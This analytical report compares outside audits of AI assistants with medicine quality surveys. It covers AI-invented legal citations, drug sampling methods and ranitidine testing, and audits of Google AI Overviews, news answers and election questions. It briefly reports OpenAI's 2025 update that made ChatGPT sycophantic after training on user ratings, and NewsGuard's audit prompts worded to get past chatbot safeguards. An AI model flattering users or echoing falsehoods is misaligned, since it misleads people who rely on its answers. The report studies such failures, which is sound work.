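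Lawyers may also be checking their work more carefully, and judges may be writing less about a problem that is no longer new. Changes in checking could instead raise the numbers. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, for comparing citations with real court records. If more opponents used them, the list could grow even while invented citations became rarer.

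A British list of cases shows no sign of slowing. The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases by 3 September 2026 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 by 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). His list includes suspected cases and covers only one country, so it does not contradict Charlotin's figures. Both lists are good evidence of a minimum number of cases, but they cannot provide a rate because nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI.

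### Two faults that users helped to expose

Complaints have been more useful when an assistant's behaviour changed suddenly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Users posted screenshots of it praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well before the release. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It acknowledged that user feedback may have contributed to the problem. The update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Developers might use these ratings to find false answers, but training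 on them can also make a model more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

In September 2025, Anthropic described a different kind of failure, in which three technical faults had made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September. The first fault began on 5 August and at first sent about 0.8 percent of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers. Anthropic could not distinguish the early complaints from those it usually received. A later change made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. By late August the complaints had become frequent and persistent enough for the company to investigate.

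Anthropic's own tests had not detected the decline that users described. One fault was hard to miss because it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. But the complaints did not reveal the causes. Some users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately lowering quality to save computing power, which it denied. Its engineers had to find the faults themselves, which was harder because the symptoms overlapped.

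Users complained about the tone in one case and a general drop in quality in the other, so neither case was mainly about factual accuracy. Flattery can include agreeing with a false belief, and a badly processed request can produce a false answer, but users could see both problems without knowing the right answer. The cases support the prediction that reports can reveal sudden, visible failures. They give little reason to expect that users would notice if an assistant began to get 3 percent of dates wrong instead of 2 percent.

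### What a useful report would record

Compulsory reporting would not be enough. American medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the reports on about 950 AI-enabled devices approved between 2010 and 2023. They concluded that the reporting system is insufficient for properly assessing whether these devices are safe and effective. The system does not cover AI assistants that answer general questions, unless they are sold as medical devices.

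*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes a reporting system for AI in general. Both developers and the people who use their models would send it structured reports. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recognise that it must give people and companies a reason to report. A developer that reports its faults honestly could otherwise look worse than one that keeps quiet. Their plan relies on government, so it could supply evidence to outside monitors but could not replace them.

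Longpre and colleagues surveyed forms for reporting problems with AI. The four forms from developers, two of them OpenAI's, cover security weaknesses or safety incidents, so someone with an ordinary false answer has no obvious place to send it. The forms in the survey range from 7 questions to 53. People who report faults want a short form, while those who receive the reports want enough detail to reproduce the problem. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, but of these details most forms ask only for the model's name.

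The FLARE-AI reporting form has six required questions and up to 30 in total. It accepts any kind of flaw and shows only the questions that fit the case. It can send the same report to several developers, security agencies and public databases. But FLARE-AI does not keep a central store of reports, so outsiders would see only what the user or the recipients chose to publish.

A report about a false answer or a bad citation would need some details that a general form may not collect:

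- the exact question and any earlier conversation, because both affect the answer;
- the full answer with its links, and a saved copy of each cited page in case the page changes;
- the date, country, product, model and type of account, and whether the assistant searched the web;
- the particular claim that the user thinks is wrong or unsupported, with the evidence;
- the result of asking the same question again in a new conversation.

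Many users would not know the model's version, and some would not want to share a conversation about their health or finances. Requiring every detail would probably reduce the number of reports, so most of these questions would have to be optional. A drug report needs only four elements, but a reviewer can often ask the doctor for more. An assistant may never give the same answer again, so the saved copy is more important.

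Even a complete report would not show how many similar questions the assistant had answered correctly, but it would give an outsider something to test. If several people reported that an assistant cited withdrawn medical studies, a tester could ask it a few hundred questions about such studies and count the errors.

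## How are medicines bought on the open market and tested?

People who buy and test medicines have to choose between looking for faulty products and measuring how common they are. Their failure rates mean little unless we know how they chose what to buy. Testing AI assistants involves the same choice. A few hundred questions about withdrawn studies would turn up bad citations, but they would not show how often an assistant cites badly in general.

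### A standard that anyone can use

Outsiders can test a tablet because the standards it must meet are public. A pharmacopoeia is a published collection of standards for medicines, and its entry for each drug sets out the tests, methods and limits. Under the United States Pharmacopeia, tablets of the blood pressure drug amlodipine must contain 90 to 110 percent of the dose on the label, and 75 percent of the drug must dissolve within 30 minutes. Another test checks that the dose varies little from tablet to tablet. A manufacturer and a university may still disagree about a result, but they can judge it against the same limits.

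FDA laboratories use the same public standard, according to *Overview of the OQS Drug Quality Sampling and Testing (DQST) Program* (Cahill, 2023). If the standard has no entry for a drug, the laboratories use the company's own method or another validated one. Outsiders usually can't see the company's method.

### One survey, from the shop to publication

*A randomised survey of the quality of antibiotics and other essential medicines* (Pisani, Rahmawati and colleagues, 2024) tested five common drugs in Indonesia: amlodipine, two antibiotics, a gout medicine and an anti-inflammatory. The researchers picked seven districts to cover areas from the capital to remote countryside. In each district, they listed the places where people get medicines, including hospitals, midwives and shops that were not allowed to sell prescription drugs. They then used software to pick outlets from the lists at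 random. They also bought samples online.

In shops, the buyers posed as ordinary customers. They asked for a particular drug and dose, in a cheaper or more expensive version, but did not name a brand. They carried prescriptions but showed them only if asked. In hospitals and health centres, staff collected samples openly.

Secrecy matters because a seller who recognises an inspector can hand over better stock. Secrecy also limits how much a buyer can ask for. Newton, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Guidelines for Field Surveys of the Quality of Medicines*, note that earlier advice was to buy 30 tablets, but many rural shops don't stock that many and asking for them would look odd. They suggest buying five to ten, which is enough for an assessment but perhaps not for a prosecution.

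Buyers in Indonesia put each purchase in its own barcoded bag, recorded the place and price on a phone, and delivered the samples to a local office every day. Staff there photographed the packaging and kept the samples in an air-conditioned room with a temperature logger. Without such records, a manufacturer could blame a failed test on how the researchers had stored the tablets.

A laboratory in Jakarta tested the samples, mostly against the American standard. All 1,274 contained the right drug, but 105 (8.2 percent) failed at least one test.

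Many testers confirm a failure before they act on it. In *Surveillance for falsified and substandard medicines in Africa and Asia*, local organisations screened medicines with the Minilab, a low-cost testing kit, and sent only the failures for full pharmacopoeia tests. This removes false alarms, but nobody rechecked the samples that passed, so the number of bad medicines the kit missed is unknown. At the University of Kentucky's hospital, the chemist Robert Lodder has screened about 350 drugs since 2020. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reports that about 10 percent failed the first screen. Lodder cleared some after a second look and reported 20 to the FDA.

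Pisani's team sent results and photographs to all 79 companies that held the licences for the products and asked them to check the batch numbers and expiry dates against their records. Forty-four companies replied with information on 578 samples, 21 of which were fake. Chemical tests alone could not have identified these fakes, because they contained the right drug. Even an independent survey may therefore need the manufacturer's help to answer some questions.

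The researchers immediately told Indonesia's regulator about suspect products and later gave it the result for every sample. They also published the laboratory methods and the data on each sample so that others could check their calculations.

### From failed samples to a failure rate

The buyers chose outlets at random, but they could not ask a pharmacist for a selection of brands in proportion to sales. Small brands therefore made up too much of the sample. Pisani and colleagues corrected for this by giving each sample a weight:

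weight = (brand's share of all sales) / (brand's share of all samples)

For example, suppose brand A has 90 percent of sales and brand B has 10 percent, but testers buy 50 packets of each. One packet of A and ten packets of B fail, so the raw failure rate is 11 percent. Each packet of A gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and each packet of B gets 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The weighted failures add up to 1.8 + 2 = 3.8 out of 100 packets, a weighted failure rate of 3.8 percent.

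In Indonesia, weighting the results by sales lowered the failure rate from 8.2 to 4.4 percent. Most failures were slight, and only 0.5 percent of medicines, after weighting, missed a permitted limit by more than 10 percentage points. The sales figures came mainly from IQVIA, a company that sells data on the drug market. Outsiders who test AI assistants have no comparable source for how often people ask each kind of question.

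### What each kind of sample can show

Newton and colleagues' guidelines, known as MEDQUARG, warn against relying on convenience sampling, in which buyers go wherever they like. A researcher hoping to publish a scandal may favour shabby market stalls, while an official who fears embarrassment may avoid them. A failed sample still proves that a bad product was on sale, but the failure rate has no reliable margin of error, and a change between years may only mean that the buyers went to different shops. Newton and colleagues treat such a survey as a first signal, like a case report of a side effect.

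With risk-based sampling, testers choose products they already suspect. They find more bad medicines for the same money, but the failure rate applies only to those products. In 2021, Indonesia's regulator found faults in 5.2 percent of 2,559 samples chosen this way and in 3.7 percent of 10,980 chosen at random.

Only random sampling can yield a prevalence, meaning the share of all products or outlets that are bad. The necessary sample size depends on the margin of error *d*:

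*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the expected share of bad outlets. Testers who can't estimate it use 0.5, because that gives the largest sample. For a margin of 5 percentage points either way, *n* is then about 384, which Newton and colleagues round up to 390 outlets.

A smaller random sample can show whether a district has a serious problem without estimating its size. In Newton and colleagues' example, testers visit up to 38 outlets and judge the district unacceptable if more than four sell a bad medicine, so they can stop when they find the fifth. The plan is meant to have a 5 percent chance of passing a district where 20 percent of outlets sell bad medicines, and a 10 percent chance of rejecting one where 5 percent do. The binomial formula instead gives chances of about 10 percent and 4 percent. A tester who cares most about catching bad districts should therefore reject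 at four bad outlets instead of five.

Smaller still is the sample needed to find a single failure. The arithmetic is that of the rule of three for drug trials. If a share *p* of products is bad, the chance of at least one failure among *n* random samples is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5 percent of products are bad, a random sample of 59 has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ chance, or just over 95 percent, of including at least one bad product. If only 1 percent are bad, the chance falls to about 45 percent, and testers need 299 samples to reach 95 percent. The formula assumes that the samples are independent and that the test catches every bad one. If all 59 packets come from one factory batch, testers learn a lot about that batch but very little about the market.

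Many published surveys don't give enough detail for readers to judge the sampling. *Substandard and falsified antibiotics* checked 82 surveys of antibiotics against the MEDQUARG list and found that they reported 42 percent of the recommended items on average. Only eight explained how the researchers chose the outlets and sample size.

### Three programmes and their failure rates

Europe's official medicines control laboratories have worked as a network since 1995. The network had 68 members from 42 countries in March 2025, according to EDQM (2025), the Council of Europe body that coordinates it. The members share work and run joint studies of particular products. EDQM's *Quality & use of medicines* lists two such studies completed in 2023, one on the antipsychotic olanzapine and one on glass ampoules that break.

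The Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2025* explains that Denmark's laboratory can't check everything about every medicine, so it chooses products with a risk-based model. A failure rate from such a programme would not show how common defects are among all medicines. EMA received 553 notifications of suspected quality defects in 2025 and confirmed 167, but this count doesn't show how common defects are either, because it has no denominator.

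The FDA's programme is also risk-based. *Drug Quality Sampling and Testing (DQST)* (2015), a manual for FDA staff, describes how officials nominate products each spring, partly from consumer complaints, and a committee selects those that seem to pose the greatest risk. Investigators then collect samples from manufacturers, wholesalers, ports or pharmacies, so many of the samples are not ordinary purchases. Under the manual, survey samples are not official samples for regulatory action, so a failed one normally leads to further investigation.

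Differences in how FDA chose its samples explain why its results appear contradictory. Its *Fiscal Year 2022 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* covers the whole programme for one year. ProPublica counted the quality tests the agency had published since 2018, excluding hand sanitisers and supplements. Oakes (2020), in *Study*, describes an FDA-led study of difficult-to-make medicines. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* for fiscal 2025 includes a search for two toxic solvents in cough and cold medicines.

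| American tests | Number | Failed | What testers chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme, fiscal 2022 (FDA) | 1,552 | 57.5% | Products under suspicion |
| Published tests, 2018–2024 (ProPublica) | Fewer than 650 | About 6% | Mostly medicines with possible quality problems |
| Dose and dissolution study (Oakes) | 252 | None | Medicines that are hard to make |
| Toxic solvents, fiscal 2025 (FDA) | Over 160 | None | Cough, cold and allergy products |

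Of the 892 failures in 2022, 592 came from checks on imports, which included sexual enhancement products with undeclared drugs. Another 228 were hand sanitisers. The FDA warns that the results don't represent the quality of marketed products overall. The two rows without failures are evidence only about the faults the testers looked for. Even if the 160 cough and cold products had been a random sample, under the rule of three almost 2 percent of such products could still contain too much solvent.

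ProPublica found that the FDA reported just over 50 quality tests in 2024. Janet Woodcock, who led drug safety at the agency for many years, told its reporters that better manufacturing was an appropriate way to maintain quality and random testing was not. She has a point about maintaining quality, since testers can examine only a tiny fraction of tablets. But random testing can reveal what share of the medicines in pharmacies is bad, which good factory inspections don't.

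In 2017 the World Health Organization pooled other people's surveys to produce its best-known figure, an estimate that 10.5 percent of medicines in low- and middle-income countries were substandard or falsified. Substandard medicines fail to meet their approved specification, while falsified ones deliberately misrepresent what they contain or where they come from. The estimate drew on 100 studies, mostly of malaria and tuberculosis medicines from shops in sub-Saharan Africa. Many of the surveys were small or unrepresentative, and none weighted its results by sales. Pisani and colleagues suspect that such surveys exaggerate the problem, as their own raw figure did.

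A later estimate is higher but narrower in scope. Rusatira, Dorado Novoa and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly one in five essential medicines fail quality standards in Africa*, pooled 123 studies of malaria medicines and medicines for mothers and children. They estimated a failure rate of 17.9 percent across 36,069 samples (confidence interval 13.6 to 22.7 percent). Regional estimates ranged from 1.3 percent in southern Africa to 21.3 percent in western Africa. The higher figure can't show that medicines have got worse since 2017, because the two estimates cover different drugs and countries.

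Studies that used anonymous buyers tended to find more failures. Sellers may give known inspectors better stock, but researchers may also use anonymous buyers more often where they expect more failures. Rusatira and colleagues' comparison between studies can't separate these explanations.

### Ranitidine and the overheated test

Ranitidine, sold as Zantac, was one of the world's most widely used heartburn medicines. In September 2019 Valisure, a private laboratory in Connecticut, asked the FDA to have it recalled after finding NDMA, a probable human carcinogen, in every version it tested. *Independent Testing of DoW Essential Medicines to Protect the Warfighter* (Light, 2026), a presentation by an employee and part-owner of Valisure, lists the number of products tested as ten.

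Valisure reported about three million nanograms of NDMA per ranitidine tablet, roughly 30,000 times the FDA's acceptable daily limit of 96 nanograms. It had used a method that the FDA had published for detecting NDMA in other drugs, which heats the sample to 130°C so that NDMA evaporates and an instrument can measure the vapour. The method works for drugs that withstand the heat, but ranitidine breaks down and forms NDMA, so much of the NDMA that the instrument measured had formed during the test.

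Valisure suspected the heat too and ran further tests at body temperature. It found NDMA in simulated stomach fluid only after adding large amounts of nitrite, which some foods contain, and argued that the drug might therefore form NDMA inside patients. The FDA's stomach simulations did not support this, and in a later FDA trial healthy volunteers excreted no more NDMA after ranitidine than after a placebo.

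The FDA told companies to use a different method that did not heat the drug. Tests with this method found far less NDMA than Valisure had reported, but some products still exceeded the limit, and manufacturers began recalls. In January 2020 another private laboratory, Emery Pharma, warned that ranitidine produced NDMA when it got warm during storage or transport. The FDA's tests confirmed that levels rose over time even at normal temperatures, and faster in the heat. Many samples had acceptable levels when the agency tested them, but it could not know how long a packet would be stored, or at what temperature, before someone took the tablets. On 1 April 2020 the agency asked manufacturers to withdraw all ranitidine from the American market.

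Valisure had found a real defect that regulators and manufacturers had missed for decades. Routine quality tests did not cover NDMA, so tablets could pass them all and still be contaminated. The Indonesian survey had the same limitation. Its researchers could not afford to test for impurities, so it could not have detected the kind of contamination that killed Indonesian children who took cough syrup in 2022.

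Valisure's headline figure was far too high, even though the laboratory had followed a published method. Repeating the test would have produced the same error, because heating the samples created NDMA. It took a different method to expose the mistake. AI testers need a similar check on whoever marks the answers, because a judge that misreads sources will report valid citations as unsupported.

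## What have outside tests of AI assistants found?

Researchers, broadcasters and companies have tested AI assistants roughly the way Pisani's team tested tablets in Indonesia. They question products anyone can use, save the answers and mark them against a standard. In early 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center found ChatGPT's search tool completely wrong on 57 percent of 200 questions, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Several later tests are much larger.

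Three of the outside tests examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used searches popular in the United States. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used health questions. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test that Oumi, an AI start-up, ran for The New York Times using factual questions.

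Other tests covered news and politics. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists assess AI assistants' answers about the news. NewsGuard, the company whose audit appears in the OECD's monitor, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false stories, as in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested answers about how to vote.

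| Test | Products and dates | Questions | Who or what marked the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | 55,393 trending searches | Grok 4.1 |
| Webb (Oumi) | AI Overviews, October 2025 and February 2026 | 4,326 factual questions | GPT-5 for truth, Oumi's own model for citation support |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, September 2026 | 3,611 health questions | GPT-4.1 for accuracy, an Oumi model for citation support |
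| EBU | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, May–June 2025 | 30 news questions in 14 languages | 271 journalists |
| NewsGuard | 10 or 11 chatbots, repeatedly since 2024 | 10 false news stories each time | NewsGuard's researchers |
| NPR | Six chatbots and four search engines, July 2026 | 30 questions about foreign propaganda | NPR's journalists |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Six models, June 2026 | 200 election questions, in English and Spanish | Seven analysts, with help from an AI model |

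### Do the links in AI Overviews support the text?

Google publishes lists of searches that are growing in popularity. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues collected these lists daily and ran the searches from a data centre in Virginia, using a fresh browser each time so that earlier searches could not influence the results. Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of the 55,393 searches, or 13.7 percent, but for 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. Just over half of the searches concerned sports, so the sample reflects what was popular that spring better than what people usually ask.

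The researchers' software saved the pages each overview cited, except those on social media and video sites. An AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then split the overviews into claims and compared each claim with all the saved pages from its overview.

| Result of the comparison | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page clearly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| A cited page supports it in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
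| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

Apart from rounding, the last three rows add up to the 11.0 percent of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. For 4.1 percent of claims, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages conflicted with each other. One overview, for example, described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to its sources, the spacecraft would only loop around it. The researchers did not separately check whether the claims were true.

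Two people rechecked 100 of the judge's verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts were too generous, one in each of the supported categories, which together hold 89 percent of all claims. If one in 20 of those claims lacked support, the unsupported share would be about 15 percent instead of 11, although two mistakes are too few for a reliable estimate. The judge also missed about one fact in six when it split overviews into claims, so those facts went unchecked.

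Other problems may have made the 11 percent too high. Many of the failed claims came from overviews that also cited social media or video pages, which the software had not saved. If those pages supported every such claim, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3 percent. Weather forecast pages also often changed before the software saved them, which is the main reason only 48 percent of claims in the climate category passed.

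Google responded that overviews sometimes draw on several pages, and that its system may run related searches and combine the results, according to NPR. Drawing on several pages does not explain the unsupported claims, because the judge compared each claim with every page it had from that overview's citations. Combining results from related searches might explain some of them, but readers still can't use the links to check a claim that relies on an uncited page.

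### How Oumi's figures changed in the press

Oumi also tested whether the answers were true, using SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers that OpenAI built to test AI models. Oumi ran the questions through Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 as the model behind the overviews. Accuracy rose from 85 to 91 percent, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article.

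In this test, an overview counted as correct if it gave the fact the question asked for, such as a year, even if it also added something false. To test citation support, Oumi's model compared every claim in an overview with the specific passages that Google's links pointed to. Oumi used only overviews for which it could find all of those passages, which left 1,609 from February. Of these, 39 percent were correct and fully supported, 52 percent were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim, and 9 percent were wrong. Of the individual claims, 67 percent were supported.

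Even a correct source did not guarantee a correct answer. When Oumi asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's list of members, which included him, but its overview stated that there was no record of his induction.

The Times reported that 37 percent of correct answers lacked full support in October and 56 percent did in February. According to Webb's figures, this comparison covers only the 158 questions for which Oumi could check the overviews from both rounds, and the percentages are shares of all answers, including wrong ones.

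| The same 158 questions | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with an unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The figures are about 42 and 60 percent of the correct answers. The press therefore slightly understated both, while the reference to 4,326 searches made the comparison look much larger than it was. The number of fully supported answers fell from about 82 to about 60, which is a noticeable drop but comes from a small part of the question set.

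The Times also reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and a 9 percent error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers. This calculation assumes that every search produces an AI Overview. If only 13.7 percent do, the rate Xu and colleagues found, the total is about seven million. That lower estimate still assumes that ordinary searches are as difficult as Oumi's questions.

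The test questions probably aren't typical of what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that OpenAI chose questions for SimpleQA that at least one AI model had got wrong. A Google spokesperson told the Times that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores differ by only about three percentage points on a smaller version of the set that Google itself corrected. That is a good answer to the complaint about errors, but it doesn't address whether the questions are typical.

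### Health questions and a judge that was too strict

Agnoli and colleagues ran their test on 16–18 September 2026. They took questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's published collection of realistic health conversations with marking schemes written by doctors. The median question was 31 words long, and 96.4 percent of the questions produced an AI Overview. The main conclusions held when the researchers analyzed only single questions of 44 words or fewer.

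The overviews contained 24,060 statements, and the researchers could compare about half of them with cited pages. A public version of Oumi's model classified 47.1 percent of those as supported. The researchers then labeled 100 statements themselves, and their labels matched the model's on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, they accepted a citation that the model had rejected. As with the heated ranitidine samples, the test itself had caused some of the failures. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 56.7 percent of the statements were supported, with a confidence interval from 45.3 to 68.6 percent.

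A further 20.8 percent of all statements were factual but had no citation. In one overview, Google advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although that advice did not appear on any of the cited pages.

The gap between these results and those of Xu and colleagues is poor evidence that Google's health citations got worse between spring and autumn. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8 percent of claims in their health category, which looks much better, but that category contained only 74 overviews, and the two teams used different questions, judges and definitions of support.

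GPT-4.1 scored the overviews against the doctors' marking schemes. The overviews earned 54.2 percent of the available points for accuracy and 21.6 percent for completeness. About 89 percent of the lost accuracy points were for leaving out something the doctors wanted, so the score does not mean that 46 percent of the content was false. OpenAI had also designed the marking schemes for somewhat longer answers than Google's summaries.

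Some errors were more serious. For 2,065 of the overviews, the doctors had listed at least one specific false or potentially harmful statement that an answer should avoid. Agnoli and colleagues found such a statement in 22.2 percent of those overviews. The overviews did better on emergencies, giving appropriately urgent advice to seek care in 94.9 percent of 413 cases.

### What journalists found in news answers

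The EBU and BBC test is the largest of these in which people marked all the answers, but also the oldest. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Journalists marked 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced each one.

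They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers, and included missing links and links that did not support the text. Significant accuracy problems affected 20 percent. Some answers named Francis as pope more than a month after his death, and one of Copilot's did so while giving the date he died.

Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Excluding Gemini lowers the overall rate of sourcing problems from 31 percent to about 18 percent. The four assistants were much closer on accuracy, each with significant problems in 18 to 22 percent of its answers.

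Unlike ordinary users, each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its material where possible, because it wanted to see how they treated its journalism. The journalists did not mark an answer down for using other sources, but the request may have led assistants to attach irrelevant pages. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked about the pope, ChatGPT cited a Wikipedia article about Yle.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, with 362 answers. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in that test to 37 percent of the BBC's 237 answers in 2025. The assistants had probably improved, especially since the BBC used paid or business versions of at least three of them in the first round and free versions in the second. However, the broadcasters had to choose the 2025 questions further in advance, so fewer were about breaking news, which is hard for assistants.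 Accuracy also improved less, with the share of answers with significant accuracy problems falling from 31 to 25 percent, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on this measure.

These results describe products that the companies have since updated. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says EBU members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but they do not appear to have published another international round.

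### Do chatbots repeat false stories?

For each audit, NewsGuard chooses ten false stories in the news and asks every chatbot about each story in three ways. One question is neutral, another assumes that the story is true, and the third is worded to get around the chatbot's safeguards, according to Euronews (2025). With ten chatbots, this produces 300 answers. The results do not show how often ordinary users receive false information, because every question is about a known falsehood and a third of the questions are worded to elicit it.

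| Audit | Repeated the story | Gave no answer | Debunked the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard reported in its headline that the rate of false information had nearly doubled in a year, from 18 to 35 percent. The share of stories that chatbots debunked also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. Both shares could rise because chatbots had gained web search and stopped declining to answer. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26 to 35 percent, a smaller increase than the one in the headline.

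The result also depends on the month in which the comparison ends. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the rate at 20 percent, so a comparison ending a month earlier would have shown almost no change. Each audit used only ten stories, so a few unusually convincing ones could have a large effect on the rate.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at more than 28 percent across 11 chatbots in January 2026. NewsGuard repeated the audit in May with the same number of chatbots and stories. The new rate is not on its public page, so readers have to request the report to see it.

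In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots and ordinary search engines the same questions and compared how often each failed to challenge a false story. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread, and wrote one neutral and one leading question about each. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled, and all six chatbots corrected the mistake.

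On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Under NPR's fairly strict standard, an answer had to correct the falsehood at the start, analyse the evidence accurately and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed one question because it first presented a fabricated news report as real and cast doubt on it only in the sixth paragraph.

To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often, even though a page of results could pass with one good link near the bottom.

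AI summaries on search pages did worse than chatbots or ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and those from DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, fell in between. The sample was also uneven, because Google showed a summary for all but three questions and Bing showed one for fewer than half.

Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. It had already updated some responses. Microsoft's summaries no longer appeared for the failed searches NPR had shared with the company. If testers asked the same questions again, Bing would therefore look better even if its summaries on other topics were no more accurate.

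The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models had given it misinformation about false claims and fake images, both before and after it published articles debunking them.

### Voting questions in 2026

De la Fuente and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and four other models in June 2026. They wrote 20 questions for each of ten American states, 15 about the practicalities of voting and five about disputed or false claims. They asked each model every question in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers.

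In English, 29 percent of the answers to practical questions were incomplete, outdated or wrong. Most of these were incomplete, and 12 percent of all the answers were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time, and Gemini did so 84 percent of the time. The other four models scored between 61 and 66 percent, including 64 percent for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. All six did worse in Spanish, where 55 percent of answers overall were accurate and complete, compared with 71 percent in English.

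Voters may see different results. For five of the six models, the researchers used a connection meant for software developers, which may lack safeguards that the companies build into their apps. They asked each question only once and chose states with changing rules or a history of controversy. Newer models have since replaced some of those tested.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, describes an October test of seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and AI Overviews. Dewey Square Group, a political consulting firm, ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9 percent were wrong or outdated, close to the 12 percent in June. Errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline, appeared in 5.9 percent of answers.

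Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

In Britain, Full Fact spent ten weeks asking leading models the same questions every day, including some about voter ID and support for asylum seekers. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers repeated answers to 22 questions, which Full Fact's staff marked by hand. Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods that the sensitive questions were about. The models sometimes presented old information as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied throughout. Both resemble errors that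 testers found in the United States, where rules also differ by place and change over time.

### Accuracy, citation support and product rankings

Most tests that covered more than one period found that answers were becoming more accurate. Oumi provides the clearest evidence because it used the same questions before and after a model change. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), which covered nearly 1,000 answers from autumn 2025 and winter 2026, also reported improving accuracy in ChatGPT and Google's AI. But it found that many answers were incomplete and that the assistants directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

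Better answers did not reliably come with better citations. In Oumi's comparison, accuracy rose while full support from citations fell. Across individual health answers, Agnoli and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between citation support and their combined score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them, at 40.4 percent and 39.2 percent. This is possibly because the model writes much of the answer from what it learned in training, and Google adds links that were not its real source. The researchers could not test this from outside.

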